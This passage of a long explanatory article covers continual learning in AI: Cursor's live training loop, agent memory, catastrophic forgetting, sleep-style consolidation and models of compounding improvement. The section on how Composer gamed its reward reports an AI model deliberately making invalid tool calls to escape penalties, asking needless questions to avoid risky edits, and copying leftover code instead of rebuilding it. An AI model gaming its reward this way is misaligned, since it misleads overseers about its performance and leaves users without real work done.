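This is good evidence that a commercial model can gain from its own use, but weak evidence about how long the gains continue. A month has room for 144 five-hour cycles, and if each raised the share of surviving edits by only 0.1%, the total gain would be about 15%. So the 2.28% gain came from few cycles or from cycles that added very little on average, and Jackson and colleagues do not report how many cycles they ran. They also don't compare the live loop with the same amount of extra training on simulated tasks.

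Federico Cassano, the research lead for the next version, Composer 2, gave the loop a modest role in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He called live training inefficient because each update needs a great deal of data and the processors sit idle while they wait for it. Simulations also allow 16 or 128 attempts at one task, while a user sees only one attempt and suffers if it goes badly. People will not use a bad model, and a model that nobody uses gets no feedback, so Cursor has to make Composer good by other means first. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied part of the infrastructure, called live training the cherry on top.

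Cursor's explanations of its larger gains fit that description. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a set of hard programming tasks, up from 52.2% for Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits more training, harder simulated tasks and new training methods, and does not mention the live loop. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as before. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it.

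One of the new methods is a form of self-distillation. When the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training program gives the teacher a short hint listing the tools that do. So a commercial model's training already includes a technique that could let a program learn from its own work, though people decide which behaviors to correct and write the procedure that produces the hints.

### How Composer gamed its reward

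*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from the live loop.

The first involved *tool calls*, the model's requests to other programs to do things like open a file. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the tool call was invalid. On a task that Composer would probably fail, a real attempt risked a negative reward, while an invalid tool call removed the example from training and avoided the penalty. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on such tasks. Cursor's engineers fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as failures.

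Tab also gets zero for doing nothing, which is correct because doing nothing is often best for the user. But a programmer who has asked an agent to repair something gets no benefit from a broken request.

The second case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote. It started asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Any one of these questions might have looked reasonable, since a question is often the right response to a vague request, but overall Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor's staff caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate of edits.

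Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is less likely to succeed in live use than in simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, but real users with work to finish are less forgiving, and each attempt is in effect a bug report. Users' annoyance discourages cheating only if it lowers the reward. In both cases it did not lower the reward enough, if at all, and further training would have strengthened the behavior if people had not changed the rules. Simulated training also needs supervision. Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted part of a program from a leftover file instead of rebuilding it, which Cursor discovered using monitoring tools.

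Users' reactions can also mislead without any hacking. Arjun Karanam is a founder of Trajectory, a start-up that sells tools for continual learning and so has a commercial stake in the subject. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, he calls feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons incredibly noisy. He says people who use coding agents tend to accept everything and discover five changes later that something has broken. He trusts edits, undos and retries more, because a correction shows what the right answer would have been.

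Composer usually got its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A fault that appears a week later can't affect the reward for the edit that caused it, and the training may even have rewarded that edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours at a time, which would make feedback rarer but let users judge a finished piece of work.

### Cursor since the sale to SpaceX

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, in a deal that valued Cursor at $60 billion, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). On November 30, SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

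A week before the sale closed, Cursor still described the live loop on its page for Composer 2.5, saying that it released an improved checkpoint several times a day. It is unclear whether the loop has continued. The companies' newer models are the Grok series, which Cursor trains jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. Cursor says the training data for Grok 4.5, released in July, included trillions of tokens from programmers' sessions with agents. This is also learning from use, but through ordinary retraining on usage logs rather than a live loop.

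Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a longer training run, examples that Grok 4.5 wrote, and reinforcement learning on prepared tasks. For Grok 4.7, Cursor cites a larger starting model and more practice on problems that take many hours. Neither account mentions live updates. Cursor may use them without advertising it, but it has given other reasons for these models' progress.

The company can still collect the necessary data. ConductAtlas, which keeps dated copies of companies' policies, recorded Cursor's terms on September 9, after the sale. They allow Cursor to store code, prompts and actions in the editor, and to train models on them, only if the user has turned Privacy Mode off. Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for Enterprise customers, so the programmers whose data trains the model may differ from those who use it at large companies.

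### Agents that remember their users

A personal agent is a program that works for one person over a long period, with access to accounts such as email and a calendar. It should be a good candidate for learning from its use. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI launched one called Dots on September 29.

OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's memory is the best guide to how such a product can store what it learns. When the feature began in 2024, ChatGPT saved a fact mainly when a user asked it to, and saved facts became outdated. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a background process that reads past conversations and rewrites a set of notes about the user. If someone plans a trip to Singapore in July, the process later changes the note to record that the trip took place. ChatGPT receives relevant notes as context in new conversations. In one of OpenAI's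 examples, a user asks what to buy for "my photography setup", and ChatGPT already has the details of the camera and its underwater housing.

OpenAI describes no change to the weights in this process. Users can read and correct a summary of the notes. However, OpenAI explains on its help pages that the summary may leave out some of what the memory system can draw on, and that the option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting the original source.

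Dots run on the model GPT-6 Astra, and a user can start a project with one in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack. OpenAI says that Dots learn from feedback, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. This could mean that Dots keep notes, that OpenAI trains the model on the feedback, or both. Most likely, Dots keep notes much as ChatGPT does, because they are part of the same product and OpenAI had rebuilt its memory system less than four months earlier. But this is an inference, because OpenAI's description of that system predates Dots.

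Less is known about Muse. Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a private workspace on Meta's computers. Meta can use the queries people send to its models unless they opt out, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). If Meta trains later models on those queries, Muse will improve from use as Meta's social chat characters did, with one new version for everybody. It is not publicly known whether a Muse agent's work for one person ever changes any weights.

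OpenAI has a similar route. When the company introduced memory in February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI could use saved memories to train its models unless the user had opted out. A remark to ChatGPT could therefore be saved as a private note within hours and, much later, be used along with millions of others to train a new model.

There are good reasons to keep personal lessons in notes. Karanam would train a model on a lesson that holds for everyone, such as the right way to use a tool that keeps failing. He would use the context for one user's preference, such as never handing work to a second agent, or for a passing fact, such as a company leaving the stock exchange. Many business customers also forbid suppliers to train on their data. Trajectory tries to get around this by generating artificial examples that are statistically similar to the customer's data.

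### How much do agents gain from experience?

OpenAI has published scores for ChatGPT's memory, which Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports:

| What OpenAI tested | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying correct as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

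These are large gains, but they came from engineers redesigning the memory system. They do not show whether ChatGPT serves someone better after a year of use than after a month. Remembering which camera a person owns is also different from getting better at giving advice about cameras.

Researchers outside these companies have tested the general idea on benchmark tasks, with mixed results, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and in *SkillLearnBench*. *From Memory to Guide* (2026) tests longer work. It compares OpenAI's coding agent Codex, given a library of stored skills, with the same agent plus Composer (unrelated to Cursor's Composer), a system that guides the agent from its memory while it works. The comparison covered 13 programming tasks and more than 335 hours of running time. On four tasks that took eight and a half hours on average, the pass rate rose from 29.9% to 37.1%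 with Composer, and the main agent used 32.2% fewer tokens. On the other nine, passes rose from 458 to 563.

The researchers were testing their own system. Both versions of the agent had stored skills, so the result shows that an agent can get more out of the experience it has, but not how much it gains by accumulating experience or whether a tenth month of work would still improve it.

A direct test of Dots or Muse would keep the underlying model fixed and give the agent the same unfamiliar tasks after one month and after twelve, with its memory on and off. Without these controls, a customer who gets better results from an agent after a year can't tell whether the agent learned, the company installed a newer model, or the customer got better at giving instructions.

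### Where the products stand

The table places each product on the four-step scale, which counts only changes to weights.

| Product | What use changes | Step | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | The shared weights, about every two hours | 2 | Set the reward and the threshold for suggestions |
| Composer's live loop, March 2026 | The shared weights, as often as every five hours | 2 | Build a good model first, design the reward and tests, watch for hacks and fix them |
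| Grok 4.5 | The shared weights of a new version | 1 | Choose the data, train the model and decide when to release it |
| ChatGPT's memory | Notes about one user | 0 | Design the memory system; users correct the notes |
| Dots | Probably notes | Probably 0 | Design the agent and give feedback |
| Muse | Unclear | 0 or 1 | Design the agent and decide how to use the queries |

Composer's live loop comes closest to a self-advancing program. It could produce several improvements a day without anyone designing each one. To qualify, it would have to keep producing them, and one comparison between checkpoints can't establish that. Composer was also a single learner, since all users got the same weights, including those whose Privacy Mode kept their work out of the training. Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions for particular organizations or types of work, which could turn it into several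 learners.

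## What stops a program from learning without end?

Cursor could release a new version of Composer several times a day, but the thousandth update may help less than the tenth. Training on new work can erase old abilities, and a network that trains for long enough may get worse at learning. Most jobs also provide few examples and unclear feedback. Each problem has a partial remedy, and some people doubt that a program has to solve them in its weights.

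### Catastrophic forgetting

When a developer changes a model's weights to teach it something new, the model can lose abilities it had before. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, and a model with two weights is enough to show it. Suppose a shipping company predicts delivery times with the formula

days = a + bz,

where *z* is 1 for a parcel that goes by air and 0 for one that goes by road. Air parcels really take two days and road parcels three. The company trains the model on air parcels, and later on road parcels.

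| Stage | a | b | Prediction for air | Prediction for road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on air parcels | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on road parcels | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Weights that fit both | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

For air parcels, *a* and *b* affect the prediction equally, so training raises both to 1. For road parcels, *b* has no effect, so training can reduce the error only by raising *a* to 3, which adds two days to every air prediction. Some weights fit both kinds of parcel, but training on road parcels alone can't find them because it never measures the error on air parcels.

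Each weight in a language model contributes to many abilities, so the same forgetting can happen on a much larger scale. According to Transformer, researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that larger language models forget more.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the remedies into three groups. *Replay* mixes old examples with new ones. If the company alternates air and road parcels, the weights settle at 3 and −1, but the company has to keep the old data. *Regularization* limits changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, as in DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation of 2017. Here it would hold *a* close to 1, which protects the air prediction but stops the model from learning the road time properly. The third group adds capacity. With a third weight *c* that counts only for road parcels, the company could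 set *c* to 2 and leave *a* and *b* unchanged.

Khurram Javed, who founded the start-up Oak Lab with the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, explains in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that updating a whole model on one example damages what it already knows. He says a batch from many users keeps any one example from changing the weights too much, and Cursor avoids much of the problem by training on large batches. But a program that learns from one person's work has only a single stream of examples.

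Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give each weight its own *step size*, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error, and have the program learn these step sizes. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would greatly change only a few weights. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model this way from the start, because an existing model has never learned which of its weights should stay nearly fixed. That makes the idea expensive to test on a large language model, and Oak Lab has not yet tested it on one.

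### Fast and slow memory

Google's Nested Learning, announced in November 2025, also lets different parts of a model change at different speeds. An ordinary language model has only two speeds, because its context changes with every token and the layers that store most of its knowledge stay frozen. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, put a range of speeds in between. They replace each storage layer with a chain of blocks, M₁ to Mₖ, and each block passes its result to the next:

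output = Mₖ( … M₂(M₁(input)) … ).

Block *i* collects corrections while the model reads *Cᵢ* tokens, then applies them all at once:

new weights of Mᵢ = old weights of Mᵢ − sum of (step size × gradient) over the last Cᵢ tokens.

The *gradient* is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. If *C* is 1,000 for one block and 10,000 for the next, the first block changes ten times for every change in the second. When new material erases something one block has learned, another block may still hold it, and training can restore it to the first.

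Behrouz and colleagues trained a model of this kind, called Hope, from scratch. The largest version had 1.3 billion weights and averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a standard model of the same size. These tests show that the design works as a language model, but they don't measure whether it can keep learning.

For that, they converted two existing Llama 3 models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In one set of tests, the models sorted short texts, such as customers' questions to a bank, into 70 to 150 categories that arrived in stages. The converted models were more accurate than models trained with elastic weight consolidation. They were also more accurate than Llama models that had the same extra training but kept the ordinary design and relied on their context.

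Another test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the models had not been trained on. The models had to study one and then the other, and translate both into English. The ordinary model lost nearly everything it had gained from studying. Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as when it had studied each language separately.

However, Hope did worse on questions about long documents when the researchers made its slowest block change more often. A block that adapts quickly also loses information quickly, so a designer has to choose how much of the model should adapt quickly and how much should retain what it has learned.

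Ali Behrouz told an investor that he doubted this work was enough to achieve continual learning. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, was harsher, telling Transformer that the idea already existed and that the method probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". The language test supports a stronger claim, but it covered only two languages, a very short sequence for a program meant to learn for years.

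### The sleep method

On October 27, 2026, Google published a blog post about a method that moves lessons from the fast blocks to the slow ones. The paper behind it, *Language Models Need Sleep*, describes a model that alternates between working and "sleeping", when it receives little or no new information. The first stage of sleep is *consolidation*. It happens just before a fast block changes, when the recent lessons in that block are at risk:

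1. The training program calculates the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of fresh weights, built like an adapter, to the next slower block.
3. It uses the model as it was as the teacher. The student is the model with the planned update and the fresh weights.
4. It trains only the fresh weights, until the student answers much as the teacher does.
5. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights in the fast block, so that the block can use that space again.

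This is a form of self-distillation in which the student is larger than the teacher. The new weights correspond to *c* in the parcel example, since training them doesn't change the older weights. But a model can't keep adding weights every time it sleeps, so the researchers suggest building in spare weights and switching them on as needed. A fast block can free up its share by moving what it has learned into a slower block, but the slowest block can't do this, so it would presumably fill up eventually.

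In the second stage, *dreaming*, the model rehearses with practice texts that it writes about what it has recently read, with some of its internal routing randomized to mix in unrelated knowledge. The training program keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few at random. It trains a separate copy of the model on each one and checks whether the copy does better on a task. The model then learns to write more texts like the ones that helped.

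The clearest test of dreaming measured how well a model answered questions about a passage after training, without seeing the passage again. SEAL is an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training material.

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary training on the text | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
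| Sleep, with four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain came from dreaming, in which the model writes practice texts about a passage. It learned far more this way than by training on the passage itself, though SEAL had already shown much of that benefit. The model learned all 200 passages together in one training run, so the results show that it can learn a larger set of facts at once, but not that it would retain the first passage after learning 199 others one by one.

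Consolidation also helped with mathematics. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights improved from 73.8% to 79.2% on the 2024 problems of an American school competition, but only from 68.1% to 69.0% on the 2025 problems. On abstract puzzles, a model with 1 billion weights reached 80%, compared with 72.5% for SEAL. The researchers used only eight puzzles and left out any that standard methods could not solve.

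Each training step during sleep takes about four times as much compute as a step of ordinary training on examples. But ordinary training took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores. If that holds for larger models, the compute sleep needs would not by itself rule out using it regularly.

*Language Models Need Sleep* cites work in which self-distillation made models quicker at familiar mathematics problems but cut their performance on unfamiliar ones by as much as 40%. The paper therefore separates learning into two stages, in the hope that a model that first stores its lessons safely can then practice without damaging them. The paper's experiments are too short to show whether this prevents the kind of collapse that Zhou and colleagues saw after eight rounds.

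Liu's main objection to Nested Learning was that people still feed the model neatly packaged data. He told Transformer that a system that learned as people do would collect its own data from its experiences, work out what problem it faced, and add the new lesson without overwriting old ones. The sleep results address the last requirement fairly well, at least for small models and short sequences. They also weaken his objection about data, because the model writes its own practice texts.

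But people still choose what those texts are about. For each task in the dreaming stage, they supply the relevant document and the measure used to judge whether a practice text helped. In the language test, the model also got prepared materials for each language. The experiments didn't require it to find the lesson in a customer's complaint or to recognize that two complaints had the same cause. In an office, it would get emails, half-finished files and contradictory instructions, and Liu's objection still applies there.

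### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. This is a separate problem from forgetting, because a network could keep every old ability and still be unable to gain another.

Part of the explanation is that training begins with random weights, so the units of a new network respond to many different patterns. Training builds on the useful ones, and the original variety, as Sutton puts it, "gets used up". Some units may also get stuck outputting zero. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every example, small changes to its weights don't affect the error, so training doesn't adjust them.

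Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the loss in experiments that *Nature* published in 2024. They had already described many of them in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023). They made thousands of small tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, and the researchers measured how well it did before moving on to the next. Later tasks were no harder on average than early ones, so a decline in performance meant that the network was learning less well.

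Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. By then, the deep network's layers no longer gave it any advantage over a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, makes a small change to the usual training method. It regularly gives new random weights to a few units that contribute little. Training then strengthens the new units that turn out to be useful. In the experiments, networks trained this way kept learning new tasks well.

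Later work has tried to combine this remedy with protection against forgetting, as the title of *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) suggests. The two goals conflict because resetting a unit harms any old ability that depends on it. The cause of plasticity loss is still under study. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites competing explanations, including silent units and changes in how sharply the error responds to each weight.

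It is unclear how much this matters for today's products. Dohare's networks were tiny compared with a language model, and a company that starts again from a fresh model every year may never reach the equivalent of the 2,000th task, though a program that a firm kept training for a decade might. Sleep could also reduce the problem, because each round of consolidation starts with untrained weights, but Google's experiments are too short to test this.

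### Low sample efficiency

*Sample efficiency* is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that language models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training. A rough check gives a smaller but still very large gap. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 146 million, while Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. This comparison is unfair in both directions, because the model learned law, medicine and dozens of languages, while the person also learned to walk, cook and read faces.

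Feedback from work makes the shortage worse. Suppose a model attempts a long task and finds out only whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is *p*, the average information in that result is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

A success-or-failure result gives a model at most 1 bit of information on average, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt, even if each attempt takes a week. A colleague who explains why the work failed gives much more information, but training on success and failure alone can't use the explanation.

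Patel sees some benefit in learning little from each result. An update that changes only what the outcome requires is less likely to overwrite other knowledge. So making a model learn more from each example may also make it forget more, unless the method limits which weights it changes.

A program can make up for scarce experience by practicing in simulation. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, gets two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game and would probably beat a human beginner who had the same time. It simulates dozens of moves for each one it makes in the real game, so it learns a great deal from little real experience but needs much more computing. Patel suggests that a language model could similarly learn a user's work by building practice tasks that resemble it and training on them overnight. He calls this speculative, because an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

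Sutton and Javed accept that a program should practice in simulation, but only if the program builds the simulation from its own experience and corrects its errors. If people build the simulation, they have to know in advance what matters. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. To make training data for it, someone would first have to hire experts to work out how such flying works. Sonya Huang of Sequoia objected that newer self-driving car companies train largely in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers repair those simulations whenever they fail to match the road.

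In the passage test, a model learned much more from one document by writing its own practice texts than it did through ordinary training. But the document contained all the facts it needed. A model preparing for a job in which the important facts are still unknown may just practice its own mistakes.

### Unclear credit

A program that does get a result still has to work out which of its actions caused it. In a simulator, it can try the same task a thousand times, change one thing at a time and compare the results. Patel argues that AI has progressed fastest in fields that allow this. Such progress requires a field to have answers that can be checked and to be *grindable*, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt the same task at once, each starting from the same point.

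Programming is easy to check and easy to practice many times. In a task like Cursor's, where a model must rebuild a missing feature, a thousand agents can each start from an identical copy of the program. Buying something from a website is also easy to check, since the item was either ordered or not, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practicing at its checkout. Patel thinks this helps explain why models improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at programming. He also mentions other causes, such as a shortage of training data with images and how much context video takes up.

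He expects this gap to close, because AI systems that write good code can build realistic copies of websites and office software. No such copy exists for an election campaign, a new business or a lawsuit. Their results come after months or years, and nobody can run the same campaign again with one speech changed.

Suppose a certain way of questioning witnesses raises a lawyer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 1,600 cases with the method and 1,600 without it. A program could run 3,200 attempts at a coding task in a day, but a lawyer who tries 20 cases a year would need 160 years, during which the law, the judges and the other side's methods would all change.

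Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thinks Patel exaggerates the difficulty. He points out in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that people can split a long task, such as preparing a tax return, into short ones and check each separately. Few people work for hours without signs of whether the work is going well, and a program could use the same signs.

This is a good reply for tax returns, because accountants know what a correct intermediate step looks like. It works less well for tasks where nobody knows that. For example, a campaign manager can check that a speech was delivered on time and without errors, but not whether it won votes.

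But people learn to run campaigns without 3,200 attempts, by looking at what happened and reasoning about the cause. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks models could learn in a similar way, by judging their own work and then updating their weights. He thinks they judge their work less reliably than people do and learn less from each update, but that these are differences of degree and both are shrinking. However, a model trained to satisfy its own judgment may learn to exploit the flaws in that judgment, much as Composer exploited the gaps in its reward.

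Patel's own proposal is similar. He imagines that by late 2027 an AI might work beside someone for a week and then get a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the developer would train the week's lessons into the shared weights. The program wouldn't have to judge every step, but it would be trained on the user's verdict instead of the real outcome. For example, a client may be pleased after a week with a legal strategy that goes on to lose the case in the eleventh month.

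### Do the weights have to change at all?

All these obstacles apply most strongly to changes in the weights, so developers might avoid many of them if a frozen model could learn well enough from its context and notes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle researchers can't resist. According to Transformer, he expects that even without a special method, larger systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

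Mowshowitz agrees that a model can do a lot without changing its weights as it works. It can have millions of tokens in its context and look up far more. It can also write tools for itself and send parts of a job to other instances. Patel's coding tool kept undoing an improvement, and Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason for the change in a comment beside the code, as programmers do for each other. He also notes that developers can retrain the model every so often, so he is claiming only that the weights need not change while the model works.

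An experiment at Anthropic supports this view. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that two Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had filled 413 files with almost a million characters and won one badge, the game's mark of progress. It once spent 17 consecutive steps creating and deleting files. Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. It recorded strategies and rules that it would otherwise have lost, and left out things it could see on the screen.

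Fable 5 is a stronger model, so the comparison does not show how many of the extra badges came from better notes. A second experiment is more informative. Claude had noted that a certain building was east of a mountain when it was actually west, so each time it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. Anthropic took the same folder and let the model review it between sessions. Anthropic also calls this process dreaming, but it changes only text. The model compared its notes with the full record of the session and found and corrected the mistake. It then crossed the mountain and reached the next city in a little under 2,000 steps.

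This is also relevant to the problem of credit, because the model found the cause of repeated failures by reading one record, without needing thousands of attempts. Still, it was a single case, and the mistake was a wrong fact that one sentence could correct.

Patel doubts that notes can carry a skill in the same way, and he uses his saxophone comparison to make that point. He also argues that a growing context is the wrong kind of memory, because compressing experience into intuitions helps people generalize. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes into running models for users, which shows where the models fail in real organizations but does almost nothing to improve them.

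Sutton and Javed's broader argument, the *big world hypothesis*, is that the world is vastly more complex than any program in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. Every program must therefore rely on rough approximations. The best approximation for one part of the world is poor for another, and no training before release can cover every part a program will encounter, so the program has to keep adjusting to the part it is in.

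Javed compares this with people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk. Over two or three years, many learn to walk again by watching their feet, which replaces the sense they had relied on all their lives. He doubts that a model can make such a deep change if it can only add context to fixed weights.

The hypothesis gives a strong reason to expect that learning must continue after release, but it doesn't establish where the program must store what it learns. A note saying that the building is west of the mountain also adapts a program to its part of the world, and Javed accepts that some lessons can stay in context. His conclusion depends on the further assumption that there are important skills a frozen model cannot learn from any text it could read.

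The experimental results are mixed. In the tests of Online Experiential Learning and CLaaS, training lessons into the weights worked better than putting them in the context, but those models had at most 8 billion weights. Much stronger models, such as Fable 5, use notes better. Even so, GPT-5.5 did worse after 400 steps of keeping its own memory than with no memory. Anthropic's review process may reduce this problem.

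A direct comparison would use one strong model and a job whose details are missing from its training, such as dispatching lorries for a particular firm. One copy would keep its weights frozen and have a long context and notes that it could revise. A second copy would also train on its experience every week, and a third would do so every three months. All three would get the same experience and the same total amount of computing. Each month for a year, researchers would give them new tasks from the job, as well as old tests to detect forgetting.

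| Result after a year | Whose view it would support |
|---|---|
| The frozen copy keeps up with the others | Lambert's, and Mowshowitz's in its strongest form |
| The frozen copy falls behind, but quarterly training closes the gap each time | Mowshowitz's view that periodic retraining is enough |
| Only the weekly learner keeps improving | Patel's, and that of Sutton and Javed |
| The copies that train lose old abilities or stop improving | None of them, because forgetting or loss of plasticity would still be the main limit |

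The job should include at least one skill that experienced dispatchers find hard to explain, such as sensing which driver is about to quit. A frozen copy that learned only the firm's written rules would not have resolved Patel's objection.

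## Does improvement from use build on itself or level off?

Improvement could build on itself if people give a program more work as it gets better, which would give it more to learn from. Improvement could also slow down, because the easiest lessons tend to come first. Economists studied both effects in factories long before anyone could study them in software.

### Learning by doing

In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), Kenneth Arrow argued that firms become more productive by producing. He cited aircraft plants, where the labour needed to build the *N*th airframe of a given type fell in proportion to N^(−1/3). Each doubling of cumulative output therefore cut the labour per airframe by about 21%. Under this formula, labour per airframe keeps falling, but each halving requires eight times the cumulative output. If the 100th airframe took 10,000 hours, the 800th would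 take 5,000 and the 6,400th would take 2,500.

Arrow also took from psychology the lesson that people who repeat essentially the same task soon gain little from it, so steady improvement requires new problems. In his theory, the new problems come from new machines, because each one changes the work. By this reasoning, a program that makes one kind of prediction 400 million times a day, as Cursor Tab did, should level off sooner than an agent that keeps taking on unfamiliar jobs.

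### An illustrative model

A short equation can show when improvement speeds up. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented:

dA/dt = k · U^λ · A^φ.

*A* is the program's ability, *U* is how much people use it, and dA/dt is the speed at which ability rises. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much more use speeds up improvement, so if λ is 0.5, four times as much use makes the program improve twice as fast. The exponent φ is positive if a better program learns more from the same work, and negative if what is left to learn gets harder.

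Now suppose that better programs attract more use, so that U = A^η. When ability doubles, use doubles if η is 1 and grows eightfold if η is 3. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k · A^(φ + λη).

If φ + λη equals 1, ability grows at a constant percentage rate, like savings with compound interest. The percentage rate falls over time if the sum is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

In one example, φ = 0, λ = 0.5 and k = 0.2 per year, and ability and use both start at 1. If η = 1, the total exponent is 0.5 and ability after *t* years is (1 + 0.1t)². If η = 3, the exponent is 1.5 and ability is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1t)².

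| Year | Ability, η = 1 | Yearly growth rate, η = 1 | Ability, η = 3 | Yearly growth rate, η = 3 | Use, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 13.3% | 4 | 40% | 64 |
| 8 | 3.24 | 11.1% | 25 | 100% | 15,625 |
| 9 | 3.61 | 10.5% | 100 | 200% | 1,000,000 |

With η = 3, the formula makes ability infinite in year 10, which can't happen. By year 9 people would have to use the program a million times as much as at the start, and the supply of customers, tasks or processors would run out first. If use instead stops growing in year 5, at 64 times its first level, ability then rises by 1.6 a year and reaches 12 in year 10, while its percentage growth rate falls every year.

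The result is also sensitive to φ. If the remaining lessons get harder fast enough that φ is −1, the total exponent with η = 3 drops from 1.5 to 0.5, which changes the explosive case into the slowing one.

The condition for acceleration can be hard to meet, as Arrow's aircraft plants show. If productivity *A* is N^(1/3), the equation becomes dA/dt = ⅓ · U · A^(−2), so λ is 1 and φ is −2. Improvement would speed up only if η were above 3, so a plant twice as productive would have to sell more than eight times as many aircraft a year.

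None of these curves goes flat, because the model puts no upper limit on ability. Such a limit is realistic for some jobs, since a law firm has only so many conventions to learn. The answer also depends on how ability is measured, because ability has no natural unit. A test score can't rise above 100%, but the length of task a program can finish has no such limit, so the same program may level off on the first measure and accelerate on the second.

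### Which of these quantities anyone has measured

Companies know *U* because they count requests. They have measured *A* at a few points, as in Cursor's single comparison of Composer checkpoints. Online Experiential Learning reports a short series in which scores on two small games were still rising after two or three rounds. Neither source has enough data points to fit a curve.

There is little evidence on η. The closest is Meta's week-long trials of its chat characters, in which seven of eight new versions made people use the characters more. This suggests that use responds to changes in a model, but a week is too short to show how many new customers a better model attracts.

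A company could estimate λ cheaply by training two copies of one checkpoint, the first on all of a month's sessions and the second on a random quarter of them. If the second copy improved half as much as the first, λ would be 0.5. Neither Cursor nor Meta appears to have published such a comparison. To estimate φ, researchers would have to give the same experience to weaker and stronger models and see which improved more. Forgetting and loss of plasticity would lower φ, while a stronger model's better judgment of its own mistakes would raise it. So nobody knows whether the total exponent for learning from deployment is above or below 1.

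### Programs that rewrite their own code

Some experiments address the question more directly by having a system change itself and then watching what happens over repeated rounds. The longest well-known run belongs to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its name comes from an older proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the newer system tests its changes instead:

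1. It starts with one simple coding agent, made of ordinary program code around a frozen language model.
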